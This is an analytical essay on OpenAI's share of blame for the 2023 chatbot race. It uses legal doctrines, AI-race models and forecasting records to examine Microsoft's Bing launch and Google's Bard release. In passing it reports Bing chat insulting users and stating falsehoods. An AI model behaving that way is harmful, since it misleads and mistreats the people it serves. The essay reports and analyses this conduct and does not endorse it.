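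- Late 2020: Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India that used "earlier models", according to a company statement in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot.
- Late summer 2022: Microsoft began testing GPT-4 with OpenAI, by its own account.
- November 2022: Microsoft was testing Bing chat on the public in India, and users had already complained about it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

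In December 2022 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Nadella how much GPT-4 had impressed his researchers. According to The Information, Nadella cut him off to ask how OpenAI had built it with 250 people, then asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?"

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, so they must already have been expecting a new Bing. The speed of OpenAI's launch also surprised them, according to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Together with the tests, this is good evidence that Microsoft planned the new Bing before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

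It does not show when Microsoft had meant to launch. If Microsoft had always aimed for early February and planned the same amount of testing, ChatGPT did not cause a rush at Microsoft, and the rule on intervening acts does not apply. If ChatGPT instead led Microsoft to bring the launch forward from April, ChatGPT would be a but-for cause of Bing's early release, but among Bing's faults, only of those that Microsoft would have found and fixed in the extra two months.

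Microsoft might not have spent those months on lab testing. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, adding that a company has to test its product with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark as an example of what is wrong with the industry. Mehdi was promoting a new product, so he had reason to present early release as a virtue. But Microsoft had been testing chatbots on the public in India since 2020, which suggests that it did work this way.

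ChatGPT also threatened Microsoft much less than it threatened Google. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft stood to gain from ChatGPT's success. The chatbot's popularity may have tempted Microsoft to move faster, but Microsoft can hardly say it was defending itself.

ChatGPT's clearest effect was probably on Bing's reception. By February, millions of people had tried a chatbot and wanted to see a better one. Engadget reports that the Bing app was downloaded 750,000 times in its first week, so Microsoft's staff need not have worried about losing attention to ChatGPT. The larger audience also meant that more people saw Bing's insults and falsehoods. ChatGPT could therefore have increased the harm even if it didn't hurry Microsoft, but making the public curious about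 chatbots is a weak reason to blame OpenAI.

### The India test and the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to catch releases like this. In a statement on its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. The board was to review the most capable models before they were released or built into a product, and Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed.

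In a June 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested it without the board's approval, and that the board found out from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely. At the time, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

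The matter came up again at the Musk trial, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked the law professor David Schizer about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without a safety review, according to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms. Earlier witnesses had described the conduct Molo asked about. Schizer disapproved of it, but his job, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained, was to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them, so his disapproval is not further evidence that the test took place.

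Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and he left OpenAI as a critic. But he was prepared to forfeit shares worth about $1.7 million rather than promise not to criticise the company, which is a good reason to think he was sincere, though not that he was right about the model. His account is plausible because Microsoft had GPT-4 by late summer 2022 and was testing Bing chat in India that November.

If he is right, Microsoft was willing to skip a review before ChatGPT gave it any reason to hurry. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT made Microsoft careless. But it also counts against OpenAI, which would have learned that its partner did not always wait for approval and still kept supplying the model.

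### What OpenAI's warning shows

Early in 2023 OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, the Wall Street Journal reported, but Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI had said that reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

The story makes OpenAI look good. By the time it appeared, Bing had publicly embarrassed Microsoft, and people at OpenAI had good reason to make their objections known. Still, the warning fits with OpenAI's decision at the time to hold back its own release of GPT-4 for safety work.

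The warning gives OpenAI's defenders nearly ideal evidence that Microsoft made an informed choice, because the people who built the model had told Microsoft that it was not ready and roughly what would go wrong. The warning also undermines Kevin Scott's claim that nobody could have discovered Bing's faults in a laboratory, since OpenAI seems to have known about faults of this general kind.

But the warning also proves that OpenAI knew about the problem. Suppose a shop sells a ladder with a cracked rung and tells the buyer about the crack. If the buyer climbs it anyway and falls, most people would blame the buyer. But if the shop knows he will rent the ladder to people who won't hear about the crack, telling him is not enough. Bing's users were like those renters, because they didn't learn of OpenAI's warning until June, four months after the launch.

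How much this counts against OpenAI depends on whether it could have refused. Microsoft's licence may have entitled it to use GPT-4 even if OpenAI advised against it. If so, OpenAI gave up its power to refuse when it signed the contracts, and by early 2023 it could do little more than object, through the safety board or privately.

However, Altman and Nadella announced the new Bing together on 7 February, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI did more than honour a contract when it appeared on stage to present a launch it had privately advised against.

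### Negligent entrustment

If a man lends his car to an obviously drunk friend who then runs someone over, the friend's decision to drive does not excuse the owner. American lawyers call this negligent entrustment. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who supplies a thing to another person and knows, or has reason to know, that the person is likely, because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm.

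This rule fits OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft better than the provocation cases do, because OpenAI handed something over. It would also deprive OpenAI of its main defence, that Microsoft chose freely. Neither the car's owner nor the decorator who left the door unlocked can use another person's choice as an excuse when that choice is what made his own act careless.

OpenAI might reply that, unlike a car's owner, it could not take the model back after licensing it, but not every American court would accept that defense. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a man who had repeatedly failed his driving test injured someone with a car that his great-aunt had paid for. The Supreme Court of Vermont allowed claims against both the great-aunt and the dealer who sold the car, although neither controlled it at the time of the injury.

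A better reply is that Microsoft, unlike a drunk friend, was one of the most experienced software companies in the world, and OpenAI could normally expect it to know what it was doing. But the words "or otherwise" are broad enough to cover a capable person who is known for taking risks, so the India test would matter a lot if Kokotajlo is right. Still, one skipped review is weak evidence that Microsoft habitually took risks.

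Like the scope-of-risk test, section 390 concerns physical harm, so OpenAI's critics can use its reasoning but can't cite it as authority. They can fairly draw from it the idea that a supplier should consider who is receiving the product as well as the product itself.

### Complicity

Criminal law can also hold someone responsible through complicity, which makes a helper answer for the crime of the person they helped. In *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), the American legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained that the law needs complicity because it does not ordinarily regard one person as the cause of another's free act, a view he shared with Hart and Honoré. Without complicity, someone who knowingly lent a burglar a ladder would not be responsible for the burglary, because the burglar chose to commit it.

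On Kadish's account, Microsoft's freedom helps OpenAI less than it first appears to. It is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI *caused* the Bing release, but not to the charge that OpenAI *helped* with it, because complicity assumes that the other party acted freely. Kennedy's lawyers could say that he had not caused Bosque's injection, and that he was not an accomplice to a crime because injecting oneself was not a crime. Microsoft exposed other people to Bing, so OpenAI cannot rely on that second point if the release was wrong.

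Complicity requires that the person who receives the help does something wrong and that the helper intends to assist or encourage it. A shopkeeper who sells ladders does not become a burglar's accomplice merely by suspecting that one of the day's customers wants one for a burglary.

OpenAI intended to help Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing. There is no evidence that it wanted Microsoft to cut the testing short, and its warning is good evidence that it did not. OpenAI was therefore not an accomplice if the wrong was the inadequate testing, but it contributed if the wrong was releasing Bing before it was ready, because it supplied the model and its chief executive helped announce the product. It is more natural to call the release the wrong, because a badly tested chatbot endangers nobody until people can use it.

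Musk's lawsuit raised the civil version of this problem with the roles reversed. He accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties to donors. The judge let the claim go to the jury, finding evidence that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. To meet the same standard against OpenAI, critics would have to show that it knew Microsoft was doing something wrong, not just risky. The warning comes close to showing this, but people often advise a partner to wait and then accept the partner's decision as reasonable, and OpenAI may have done the same.

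Moral blame can be partial. OpenAI knew of the danger, supplied the model and took part in the announcement, so it bears some blame for Bing even if ChatGPT had no effect on Microsoft's plans. It bears less blame than Microsoft, which controlled the testing and the launch date and had received the warning.

### "We made them dance"

Microsoft also provoked Google. In an interview with The Verge in the week of the Bing launch, Nadella called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would want to show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he said, as quoted in Fortune. The speed of Microsoft's launch caught Google off guard, according to another Fortune article (2023).

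OpenAI said nothing like this about ChatGPT. Nadella openly wanted a reaction, and both Blomberg's argument and the experiments with Adam and Ben suggest that a person who intends a result deserves more blame for it than one who merely risks it. But wanting Google to compete is not the same as wanting it to overrule its safety reviewers. Later in 2023, Nadella attributed the challenge to "exuberance" (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*). That sounds right about his tone, but it does not change what he wanted at the time.

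The dates limit how much Microsoft could have contributed to Bard's release. Google had already declared its "code red" and announced Bard when Nadella made his remark. Bing's launch could have influenced Google most in the six weeks after it, when Google was deciding whether to open Bard to the public over its reviewers' objections.

OpenAI is therefore connected to Bard in two ways. ChatGPT alarmed Google directly, and OpenAI's model allowed Microsoft to alarm it again. If a free choice ends responsibility, the connection through Bing is especially weak, because it depends on Microsoft's free choice as well as Google's. On Zimmerman's and Kaiserman's view, Microsoft's wish to make Google dance does not in itself reduce OpenAI's blame, but it does matter how much difference ChatGPT made.

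Suppose OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and Microsoft had launched Bing chat on 7 February anyway. Google would have faced a chatbot stronger than ChatGPT, in its most profitable market, from a company that was publicly daring it to respond. It would very likely have declared a "code red" then, about seven weeks later than it did. In that case, ChatGPT only made Google react sooner. Google might have hurried even more without ChatGPT, because it would have had less time to catch up.

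OpenAI's critics can still point out that Bing could alarm Google only because it ran on GPT-4. Nadella's outburst at Lee suggests Microsoft had nothing as good of its own. So the Bing launch is a reason to blame OpenAI less for releasing ChatGPT, but it makes OpenAI's decision to supply GPT-4 more important.

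## Could OpenAI have foreseen the rush?

How much OpenAI is to blame for launching ChatGPT and for supplying GPT-4 to Microsoft depends on what a reasonable company in its position would have expected at the time of each decision. The answers differ because OpenAI learned a great deal between November 2022 and March 2023.

### What has to be foreseeable

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where a ship-repair firm was welding. The firm's manager stopped the work, made inquiries and decided it was safe to carry on. About two days later the oil caught fire, probably because molten metal had landed on floating cotton waste, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

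The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, decided the case in 1961. Under an older rule, a careless person had to pay for all the direct results of their carelessness. The Privy Council replaced this with a rule that they had to pay only for harm of a *kind* that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A reasonable person would have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf. But the trial judge had found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so the company did not have to pay for the fire.

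*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows that a person can be liable for an injury without being able to foresee exactly how it would happen. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole and exploded, severely burning the eight-year-old. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but a child playing with a paraffin lamp might obviously get burned. The House of Lords held that this was enough for liability, even though the burns were worse than expected.

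The answer depends largely on how one describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. A splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The relevant kind of harm is rivals releasing chatbots sooner and with less review. Foreseeing only that competitors would react is too broad a test, because competitors react to every successful product. But OpenAI did not need to foresee the telescope error, Bing's insults or Alphabet's $100 billion loss, and nobody could have predicted a detail like Google overruling two of its reviewers in March.

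How likely the harm must be depends on whether there was a good reason to take the risk. The owners of two ships damaged in the same Sydney fire brought their own claim, with different evidence, and won in 1966. In their case, the trial judge had found that a fire was possible but very unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk if avoiding it has no downside, and spilling oil into a harbour benefits nobody. ChatGPT was useful to millions of people, so a mere possibility that it would set off a rush would not have been a good enough reason to withhold it.

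### Evidence that the reaction surprised OpenAI

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" in its launch post, so it did not invent the label later as an excuse. In the Musk lawsuit, Altman also described the release as a preview that used existing technology, according to GeekWire. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI's customers were already using widely. In their CSET paper, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this was presumably why OpenAI had not published the kind of detailed safety testing for ChatGPT that it later published for GPT-4.

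Recent history also gave OpenAI some reason to expect a mild reaction. OpenAI had been selling access to its language models since 2020, yet Google had still held back its own chatbots. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, Google did not declare a "code red".

OpenAI's staff had expected far fewer than the million users who arrived in five days. The court records add evidence that is harder to fake, because it concerns a mistake that hurt the company. In mid-January 2023, Altman told Nadella that the only real reason to rush out a paid version was that "we are just so out of capacity". About two weeks later, he reported six million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and said it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. A company that expected such demand would have tried hard to prepare for it.

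OpenAI's failure to expect ChatGPT's popularity counts in its favour, because that popularity was a necessary step towards the rush. *Hughes* might seem to make the *extent* of ChatGPT's success irrelevant, but the paraffin lamp in that case could have burned a child without exploding, whereas a chatbot that attracted only a few thousand researchers would probably not have alarmed Google at all.

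The board's ignorance of the launch is more ambiguous evidence. It fits Altman's account, since executives do not usually brief directors on a minor preview. But Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who learned of ChatGPT from social media, testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen this way. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she thought OpenAI's processes were inadequate for decisions with a "material impact on the mission". Altman acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the board about this release, though he said the board had been talking about a chat product for months.

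If Altman is right about those months of discussion about a chat product, OpenAI had time to consider how competitors might respond. The legal test also depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, and careless people are often sincerely surprised by the results of their actions. OpenAI's surprise is good evidence that it did not intend a rush, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen one.

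### What researchers already knew about AI races

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford, presents a mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. If a team wins, *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest total of capability plus (1 − *s*). A team can therefore make up for being slightly less capable by giving up the same amount of safety.

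A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it hates to lose. If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d* with a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To stay ahead, the leader must keep the first value from exceeding the second, so its safety level can be no higher than *d*/*e*.

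If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, so closer races are more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. ChatGPT, which was free to use, showed every competitor what OpenAI could do.

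The model's numbers do not apply to search chatbots, because it assumes a single race to build an extremely powerful AI, whereas Google could improve Bard after a poor start. But the model described the relevant kind of harm nine years before ChatGPT.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by OpenAI's own employees, applied the idea to companies. It described responsible development as including safety tests, a study of the likely social impact before release, and a willingness to delay. All of this takes time and money. If the biggest reward goes to whoever finishes first, then when one company speeds up, its competitors can expect to finish lower and have a reason to cut their own safety work to catch up. If every company does this, they end up in roughly the same positions but with riskier products.

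Askell and colleagues asked why the same thing doesn't happen in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where companies also gain from reaching the market early. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products more costly in established industries. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is.

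This is close to what critics say happened at Google. In the paper's example, a company speeds up by cutting safety work, and nobody has shown that OpenAI launched ChatGPT that way. But the competitors in the example respond to falling behind, and they would fall behind however the other company sped up.

The paper is weaker evidence about how *likely* a rush was. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first may bring no advantage in AI, cited research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better, and described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. They explained how a race could start, but did not predict that a free preview of an existing model would start one.

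The people who launched ChatGPT may not have read the paper, but that would be a poor excuse, because a reasonable company is expected to use what its own policy researchers know. In its charter, OpenAI had also warned about races, though with far more powerful systems in mind.

### What OpenAI wrote about acceleration in March 2023

The most direct evidence of OpenAI's thinking is the system card published with GPT-4 in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its short section on "acceleration" cites the paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as background. OpenAI feared that racing would lower safety standards, which is the same kind of harm as the rush.

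OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, to study this risk for GPT-4. It asked them how changing the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the product, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so readers cannot tell whether six months would have made much difference.

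OpenAI then added that it had learned from its "recent deployments" that quiet publicity may do little to prevent acceleration, particularly when a product offers "novel accessible capabilities". It did not name those deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious example, because OpenAI had launched it quietly and anyone could use it.

A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competitors' products in other countries. OpenAI also listed conditions that can speed up a race, such as government innovation policies and the informal spread of know-how between scientists. It described its forecasting method as experimental.

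If OpenAI learned from ChatGPT that quiet launches do not prevent races, it did not know this when it launched ChatGPT. It is therefore mostly unfair to treat this section as a confession about ChatGPT, as critics sometimes do.

But the remark could also count against OpenAI. If OpenAI kept the ChatGPT launch quiet partly to avoid alarming competitors, then it had foreseen the danger in November 2022 and misjudged how to prevent it. A more ordinary explanation is that companies don't spend much on publicity for something they regard as a preview. Altman's account, as GeekWire reports it, supports this explanation and doesn't mention any worry about a race.

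### When the forecasting began

OpenAI has not published the date it hired its forecasters, so it is unclear whether it did so before or after the ChatGPT launch. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and that month began planning the model's release and recruiting outside testers. The forecasting was complete by 14 March 2023, when the results appeared. ChatGPT came out roughly in the middle of that period.

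OpenAI credited Alan Hickey, Cullen O'Keefe, Sarah Shoker and Daniel Kokotajlo with the acceleration forecasting. Kokotajlo is the researcher who later described the Bing test in India. OpenAI hired him about a year after he published a set of AI predictions in 2021, according to the blog post *Introducing AI 2027*. His part in the work therefore probably began no earlier than 2022, but the project may have started before he joined.

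The forecasters compared GPT-4's publicity with GPT-3's, which may mean that OpenAI wrote the questions before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, ChatGPT would have been the more natural comparison. But GPT-3 was also the last whole-number version before GPT-4, so this is weak evidence.

If the work began in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI was studying how one launch might set off a race while it prepared to launch ChatGPT, which did set one off. It would then be hard to argue that nobody at OpenAI had thought of the risk. If the work began in January 2023, it looks like a sensible response to an unpleasant surprise. A dated email or contract could show when it began. Until one appears, it would be unfair to use the forecasts to criticize the ChatGPT launch.

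### Hindsight bias

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as predictable. He gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

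Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while students who read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among students who did not know the outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

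Like the students who knew the result, everyone who now judges the ChatGPT launch knows what followed. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that simply trying to ignore this knowledge does not work. It is safer to rely on what people wrote before the launch. The 2019 paper was written before it, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner published the CSET paper almost a year after. McCauley's description of ChatGPT as a "major release" also came later, when the launch's importance was already obvious.

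Hindsight can mislead OpenAI's defenders too. Once the public was astonished by ChatGPT, it was easy to say that no one could have predicted its success. Staff who guessed too low had good reason to remember their surprise, because it makes a good story and excuses the company.

### Before ChatGPT

On 29 November 2022, a careful person at OpenAI could have known that a race was possible and roughly how it would damage safety. They had much less reason to expect that ChatGPT's launch would start one, since similar models had not.

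That probably makes the rush foreseeable under the lenient American rule on later negligence but not under Lord Reid's test, which requires the later act to have been very likely.

A sensible middle position on moral blame is that OpenAI should have considered whether its launch might set off a rush. It could have told its board about the launch and asked a few forecasters how Google might respond, neither of which would have taken much effort. OpenAI may have considered the risk informally, but there is no public evidence that it did. If it did not, that was a fairly small fault, because the forecasters might well have said that a rush was unlikely, and OpenAI could then have reasonably gone ahead.

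### After Google's "code red"

By the end of December, OpenAI could foresee the rush without relying on a theory of races, because the New York Times had reported that Google was already in one. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly criticized Google's plan to "recalibrate" risk, which shows that he understood what kind of harm was coming.

This knowledge affects how we should judge what OpenAI did next, but it cannot make the November launch more blameworthy. Withdrawing ChatGPT would probably not have calmed Google, which had already seen what the chatbot could do. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for it on 1 February, but that probably made little difference to safety at other companies.

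Supplying GPT-4 for Bing was more serious. By then, OpenAI could expect a stronger chatbot in Google's main market to put more pressure on Google, which was already relaxing its reviews. OpenAI's warning to Microsoft shows that it also expected problems with Bing itself. The rush was now very likely, which meets even Lord Reid's standard. OpenAI's remaining defence is that its contracts may have prevented it from refusing.

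### After Bing and Bard

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it had already seen Microsoft and Google embarrassed, and it published its forecasters' advice the same day. It could no longer claim to be surprised by a further rush. The forecasters made their predictions before the release, so hindsight bias is not a concern.

But GPT-4's public release could have done little to cause the failures of Bing and Bard. Bing was already running on the model, and Google had already announced its plans and relaxed its standards, though the release may have strengthened Google's resolve in the last week before it opened Bard to the public. OpenAI therefore had the most foresight about the launch that contributed least to the original rush.

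The GPT-4 release matters more for the general acceleration of AI afterwards. OpenAI knew of a specific precaution, delaying the release by a further six months, and had a prediction that it would help. Most people accused of negligence have less information than that. OpenAI also did not launch GPT-4 especially quietly. The abstract of its report advertised a score in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam.

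OpenAI also had reasons not to wait. It had spent six months on safety work, and it described the release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from real use. Microsoft had already given the public access to the model, so a delay by OpenAI might have achieved less than the forecasters expected, depending on when they made their predictions. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". This may have slowed imitators, though it also protected OpenAI's lead.

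These reasons may be good enough, but OpenAI did not weigh them against the forecasters' advice in the system card. It also did not say whether the forecasts had led it to delay GPT-4 at all.
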